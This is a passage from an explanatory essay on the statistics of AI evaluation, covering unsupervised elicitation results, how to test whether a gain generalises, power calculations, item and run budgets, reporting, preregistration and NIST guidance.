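The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

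| Task | Test examples | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 2,971 | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? | 1,000 | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 933 | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The method also nearly matched training on correct labels at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached about 80%, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues were sceptical of results this good, so they removed the labels from the data file and reran the method, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model. These checks make an accidental leak of labels unlikely, but they do not show how the method performs on other kinds of task, for which the relevant number of items is closer to four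 than to several thousand.

Wen and colleagues also constructed a task on which they expected the method to fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem. They conclude that the method can elicit a concept only if it is "salient" to the model, meaning that the model readily uses it to make sense of the examples.

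A harder case is one in which the right concept is salient but another is more salient. To test this, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

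The mathematics problems were the same throughout, so the loss came from the added remark. Testing more unmodified problems could not have predicted the loss, since none contained such a remark. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples. Most of the computer commands available for training an unsupervised detector of malicious ones will be harmless. They measured performance as the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is guesswork. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a detector trained on a separate set of easy, labelled questions with a 70-billion-parameter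 Llama model. The same approach reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods often assigned about as much confidence to their verdicts on the opinions as on the mathematics. Combining several methods helped, but not reliably. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used unusually convenient data.

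This is a reasonable criticism of the earlier data sets, but it is not a direct test of Wen and colleagues' method. Canavan and colleagues replaced the original search with a procedure that needs less compute and had given similarly accurate labels in previous work. They put the resulting labels in the prompt and did not test any method that fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning on self-generated labels might cope better with a misleading remark, or it might entrench the mistake further. Canavan and colleagues also built their data sets to expose weaknesses, so the losses they measured do not estimate the average loss on real tasks.

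### One large gain on five similar tasks

Results on agents' capabilities can rest on even fewer items. In a 2026 experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a poetry judge's hidden preferences. It wrote instructions for another model, had the resulting poems scored and revised the instructions, but it could request only a limited number of scores. Under the elicitation method, the agent was told that near-perfect results were possible and was given general advice on how to search. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with a summary of progress.

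The method roughly doubled the final score at every budget. The average score rose for all five judges, but five are too few for a two-sided sign-flip test to give a significant result. The error bars measured variation between runs, so they did not show how well the method would work with other judges.

Part of the gain carried over to another model. When the researchers told an agent based on GPT-5.5 only that high scores were achievable, its score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. But this gave the agent true information about these tasks. An evaluator could not honestly say the same about a task that has no near-perfect solution, or one where nobody knows whether such a solution exists. An agent that believed the claim there might waste its budget looking for improvements that don't exist.

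## What evidence would establish that a gain generalises

Evidence that a gain generalises has to come from tests that vary the things the claim covers, such as the judges or the task. The experiment with five poetry judges showed that one method can raise an agent's score on one kind of task. More runs with the same judges would make that result more precise. Adding a sixth judge would test whether the method works for other hidden preferences, and using a task unrelated to poetry would test whether the method's advice on searching is useful more widely.

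### From fresh runs to independent replication

The table lists the main tests in order of how broad a claim each can support. A task family is a group of items that share a source or design, such as all the tasks from one codebase.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs on the same items | The luck of the runs | Items, language model, team | A gain that came from lucky runs |
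| New items from the same source | Items and runs | Source, language model, team | A gain that rests on a few items, or a method fitted to them |
| New task families | Sources and kinds of task | Language model, team | A method that exploits a feature of one source |
| New models or training methods | The model under test | Team, code, scoring | A method that suits one model's habits or one way of planting a behaviour |
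| Replication by another team | Code, scoring and, ideally, items | The written description of the method | Bugs, leaked answers, unrecorded help, selective reporting |

If the invented team made another 20 runs per arm on items A to H, the standard error for those eight items would fall from 3.8 to 2.7 points, but the standard error for new items would hardly change. The team could use the new runs to check whether D and E really gain about 60 points each before anyone looks for the cause.

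A broader test does not necessarily include the narrower ones. If the team tried its method on ten language models, but only on items A to H, it would learn a good deal about how the method works across models but very little about whether it works on other items. What a replication shows also depends on what the second team changes. A team that reuses the original code and items will repeat any mistake in the scoring rule. If it instead works from the written description and finds its own items, it can discover that the method depends on advice its builders never wrote down.

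Broad tests are harder to interpret when they fail. If another team uses a new model on new tasks and finds no gain, the model, the tasks or an error in either team's code could be responsible. Running both arms on every combination of several models and several task families helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tasks. *AuditBench* could trace most of the gain from text completion to one of its two planting methods because it had combined every behaviour with both.

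### Leave-one-family-out testing

Few teams can afford to reserve several task families for a final test. Leave-one-family-out testing uses every family for both building and testing, though never in the same round:

1. Set one family aside.
2. Build the method on the remaining families, including every choice of prompt, setting or variant.
3. Freeze the method and measure its gain over the baseline on the family set aside.
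4. Start again from scratch with another family, until each has been left out once.
5. Average the gains.

In the earlier case, D and E share a codebase and the other six items each come from a different one, which makes seven families. An automatic prompt optimiser builds the method, and whenever it tunes on D or E, it adds a tip about a quirk of their codebase. In the round that leaves out D and E, it doesn't add the tip, so neither item gains anything. In each of the other six rounds, the left-out item has the same gain as measured before, between −5 and 0 points. The average gain over the seven families is about −2 points, compared with 13.1 points when the team tuned and tested on the same items.

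If the method instead works by making the agent check its answers, the optimiser may find this behaviour using only the other families. D and E would then still gain 60 points in the round that leaves them out. The average gain would be 13.1 points if items are weighted equally and 6.4 if families are, so the team should choose the weighting in advance.

The team rebuilds the method without D and E, then tests it on them. Dropping D and E from the average would show how much the result depends on them, but it would leave the method unchanged.

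The procedure works best when a program builds the method. A person who has read the transcripts for D and E can't forget them in the next round, so a team that builds its method by hand needs different builders for different rounds, or a family that nobody has seen. The final score applies to the building procedure rather than to any single version of the method. If the team then builds a version on all seven families, no untouched family is left to test it on.

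The procedure also leaves the number of families unchanged. Seven families give seven gains, and any two rounds share most of their development data, so even a standard error calculated from the spread of those gains is approximate.

### How many items a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gain of a given size if that gain is real. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent items needed. With the same number of runs in each arm, it becomes

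N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²/m) / Δ²

Here Δ is the true average gain the team wants to detect. As before, τ² is the variance of the true gains between items, σ² is the variance due to luck in one run of each arm, and m is the number of runs per arm on each item. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

In the invented data, τ² + σ²/m is 842 with 20 runs per arm, so the team needs 7.85 × 842 / 13.1², or about 39 items, to detect a gain of 13.1 points. Allowing for the t-distribution adds about two items. With eight items, the team would detect a true gain of that size only about one time in five.

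The table gives the number of items for other gains and numbers of runs, rounded up:

| True average gain | 1 run per arm | 20 runs per arm | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 969 items | 265 items | 228 items |
| 10 points | 243 items | 67 items | 57 items |
| 13.1 points | 141 items | 39 items | 34 items |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items. Miller's example, which seeks a difference of only 3 points between two models, therefore requires 969 questions even with no run noise. He concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. *BudgetBench* (2026), which compares ways of managing an agent's memory, suggests 100 or more items per task family for a paper that ranks strategies. Both figures are useful starting points, but the number an experiment needs depends on how large the gain is and how much it varies.

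The team should set Δ to the smallest gain that would matter to it. Using the 13.1 points it observed would be optimistic if it chose this method for its high score. τ is harder to set. Eight normally distributed gains with this spread would be consistent with a τ anywhere from 16 to 58 points, and over that range the required number of items rises from 18 to 159. Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier data with many runs per item. If the items come in clusters and the analyst uses only some of the items for the estimate, he advises sampling whole clusters to preserve the correlations within them.

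Clustering also increases the number of new items needed. If the items come from codebases with five tasks each, and the gains within a codebase have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The team then needs about 70 items from 14 codebases instead of 39 independent items.

The choice of items can matter as well as the number. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reanalyses public results to find what share of a benchmark's tasks is enough to compare two systems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks from real repositories, one way of allocating tasks between groups needed 75% of the tasks when the decision rule had no margin, 50% with a margin of 5 percentage points and 25% with a margin of 10. With 75% of the tasks and no margin, guaranteeing at least one task from every repository brought the share of unresolved comparisons below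 the 25% target, but a proportional rule did not. On tau-bench, a customer-service test, taking the cheapest tasks first never gave the required coverage, so a team that chooses cheap tasks to save money may end up testing a different kind of task.

### How many runs per item

The hypothetical team made 160 runs per arm. If it had spread them over 160 items with one run each, the variance of the average gain would have been (724 + 2,359)/160, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 10.3. The power to detect a gain of 13.1 points would have been about 85%.

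That comparison treats items as free, although they are often the main expense. Let c be the cost of obtaining one item and r the cost of running both arms on it once. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c + mr) items. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance of the average gain = (τ² + σ²/m)(c + mr) / B

Multiplying out the brackets produces two terms that depend on m. The term τ²mr grows with m, because the team spends money on runs that it could have spent on items. The other term, σ²c/m, shrinks as the luck of the runs averages out. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of runs per arm:

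m = (σ/τ) × √(c/r)

The budget does not appear in the result, so a larger budget should pay for more items, each with the same number of runs. In the invented data σ/τ is about 1.8. Suppose that one run of both arms costs $10 and the team has $9,600:

| Cost of an item | Best number of runs per arm | Items the budget buys | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 320 | 2.4 points |
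| $100 | 6 | 60 | 4.3 points |
| $1,000 | 18 | 8 | 10.3 points |

At $1,000 per item, the team's original design of eight items with 20 runs each is close to the best it could do. The team would then have spent its money well but erred in its pooled analysis and the claim it made. At $100 per item, 20 runs per item would be wasteful, because the same budget would buy only 32 items and leave a standard error of 5.1 points.

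The exact number of runs seldom matters much. If each item costs $1,000, using ten runs per arm instead of 18 on the same budget would raise the standard error by only about 0.2 points. This leeway helps because the team has to guess σ/τ before it collects any data. At least two runs per arm are useful because the team cannot separate run noise from item-by-method variation with only one.

### Where long tasks run out

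METR's work on long tasks shows how quickly a real evaluation can reach this limit. METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more.

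To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. It has plenty of shorter tasks but very few longer ones. As this would suggest, the interval around 16 hours is lopsided, extending from about 8 hours to more than 48. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose success rates varied as much between the five longest tasks as the baseline's do in the invented data. The average over the five would then have a standard error of at least 17 percentage points, however often METR ran each task. Increasing the number of these long tasks to 39 would take at least 544 hours of human work, even with only one attempt at each of the 34 new tasks.

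Anyone comparing two elicitation methods on such tasks would face the same shortage, since even five wins out of five are too few for a significant result on a two-sided sign-flip test.

### What a report should contain

A reader can judge how far a gain generalises only if the report says what the evaluators sampled and what they left out. The table shows what the invented team could write, supposing that its items are bug fixes from software projects with good automated tests:

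| What to report | The invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Bug fixes in projects with good automated tests; items chosen by hand |
| Unit of resampling | The item: average gain 13.1 points, 95% interval −11 to +37 |
| Per-item results | Successes and runs in both arms for each of A to H |
| Spread of gains | Estimated standard deviation of the true gains: 27 points |
| Share of items helped | Large gains on 2 of 8 (95% interval 3% to 65%); no loss above 5 points |
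| Variants tried | One, with no earlier versions |

The unit of resampling is whatever the analyst imagines drawing again when calculating uncertainty, whether runs, items, families or models. An interval from resampling runs can look identical to one from resampling items, so the analyst has to state which unit was resampled. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which at least shows readers how many independent groups a score is based on.

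He also recommends publishing the correlation between the two arms' scores. If a report gives only the two standard errors and this correlation, readers can still work out the standard error of the gain:

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation )

With the invented team's figures, this gives the same 10.3 points as before.

Per-item results are even more useful, because readers can calculate the spread, leave out items, group them differently or combine them with results from another study. A team that wants to keep its questions out of future training data can replace them with labels such as A to H and publish the number of successes and runs for each, with a description of the item's source and type.

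*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, gives another argument for repeated runs. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. A user can work around the first agent's failures because they are predictable. The researchers ask evaluators to publish how much each task's results vary between runs. Those figures would also give other teams the σ² they need to plan an experiment.

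### Preregistration and official guidance

Reporting every variant depends on the honesty and memory of the people who tried them. Preregistration means writing down the plan before collecting the data, so that others can compare what a team did with what it planned. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a preregistration protocol for AI evaluation. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers it. The team may later deviate from the plan but must document and justify the change.

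Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which have an incentive to show that their products work and have sometimes withheld evidence that they do not. They complain that in recent system cards, the documents published with new models, developers justify their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity and give very little information about whether they ran others and left them out.

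A registered plan could fix the source of the items, the rule for including them, the primary test and the number of variants before anyone sees a gain. But registering a flawed analysis does not correct it. If the invented team had preregistered the pooled z-test, it would still have reported p = 0.02, and the result would have been just as misleading about new items.

The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mentions preregistration only in its glossary, which calls it best practice. The document says that greater diversity among items supports broader inferences and reduces the risk that shared quirks affect the results. It advises evaluators to inspect items by hand and, where possible, to use power analysis to choose how many to include. It also asks for standard errors or intervals.

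This advice is sound, but it doesn't cover how to generalise from a set of items to a population. The document is for evaluators who use existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to build one, and it excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow its advice on error bars by resampling runs but not items. The document also doesn't mention that a more diverse set of items usually has a larger τ, so the evaluator needs more items for the same precision.

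NIST's draft guidance is more relevant to this question. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft, AI 800-2, which covers setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats randomness in a model's answers and the "hypothetical sampling of test items" as sources of variation that add together. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-level results and qualify their claims. It also warns that the analysis may not account for variation in prompt format or task conditions.

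The word "hypothetical" is accurate because most evaluators pick their items by hand and still have to argue that these items resemble the target population. AI 800-3, NIST's companion guidance on statistical models, asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. With that information, readers can at least see what the evaluators have to show.

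NIST has also begun testing models on data that their developers cannot see. According to the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply a private dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. This prevents models from training on the data and builders from reading the items while they tune a method. A developer could still submit many versions and publicise the best score, so keeping the data private does not remove the winner's curse.

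The programme's sample of tasks is also small and not random. It started with three tests and results from a single model, although NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. In the early phases, NIST will select data providers by how easy their tests are to integrate and how much impact it expects from them. Those criteria are sensible for a new programme, but they do not make the datasets representative of any larger group.

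NIST's *FAQs* tell readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme has few datasets and tasks. They say some generalisation might be possible in some circumstances with many datasets. Developers who announce a good result on private test data should include the same warning.

### When enough items are too expensive

Many teams will say they can't afford 39 items, let alone 159. CUAD's contracts cost nearly $4,000 each, and at that price 39 items would cost more than $150,000. Requiring that many items before anyone may report a gain would suppress useful early results and favour the richest laboratories.

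This is a good objection to such a rule, but it does not make eight items more informative. The evidence needed also depends on what the team intends to do with the result. If the method costs no more than the baseline and the team must choose one tomorrow, it can reasonably choose the method, because 13.1 points is still its best estimate of the average gain. Telling other people that the method works on tasks of this kind requires stronger evidence.

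The easiest response is to make a narrower claim. *BudgetBench* does this even though it has 89 items per task, far more than many elicitation studies. It describes its main experiment as a check that the test system works, not as a comparison with enough power to rank strategies, and says that tight intervals from a single run of the set would create "false precision". The invented team could report that its method greatly improved success on two of eight tasks, describe those two, and offer the average gain as a reason for further study.

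Evidence about why a method works can support a broader claim even with few items. In the earlier example, suppose the team suspects that the baseline's program cuts off long instructions. It can test this by rerunning the baseline on the same items with the full instructions and no other changes. If D and E then improve as much as they did with the complete method, the team has found the cause of the gain on those items.

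Suppose the evaluators then draw eight new tasks, two of which have long instructions, and predict that only those two will gain. If the eight gains are the same as before, with the two large ones on the predicted tasks, the t-test on the average gain will again give a p-value of 0.24. But there are 28 ways to pick two tasks out of eight, so if instruction length had nothing to do with the gains, the chance of the two largest falling on the predicted pair would be 1 in 28, or 0.036. If four tasks had long instructions and four had short ones, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 70.

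The team must make the prediction before it sees the gains. Noticing afterwards that D and E both have long instructions does not count as evidence, because any two tasks have something in common. Even a successful prediction can mislead if all the tasks with long instructions come from one codebase, since another feature of that codebase might have caused the gains.

Pooling several small studies can also provide evidence that no single one could. Suppose five teams each test the same frozen method on eight items from a different source, and each gets a standard error of 10.3 points. If the true average gain is the same for all five sources, pooling the studies reduces the standard error to 4.6 points, about the same as one study with 40 items. If the true averages differ between sources with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pooled standard error is 6.4 points. This estimate is less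 precise but supports a broader claim, because it includes variation between sources that no single team could have measured.

Pooling requires the teams to use comparable baselines, publish their per-item results, and test on different items. The studies that Hardy combined all used the same 10 exam questions, so adding a hundred more studies like them would not increase the number of items.

The greatest danger in pooling studies is that only the successes will be available. If a method had no effect and teams published only when their average gain was above zero, the published gains would average about 8 points. Pooling more of these studies would leave the false gain in place while shrinking its nominal standard error, from 4.6 points with five studies to 3.3 with ten. With ten studies, a method that does nothing would usually appear to give a statistically significant improvement.
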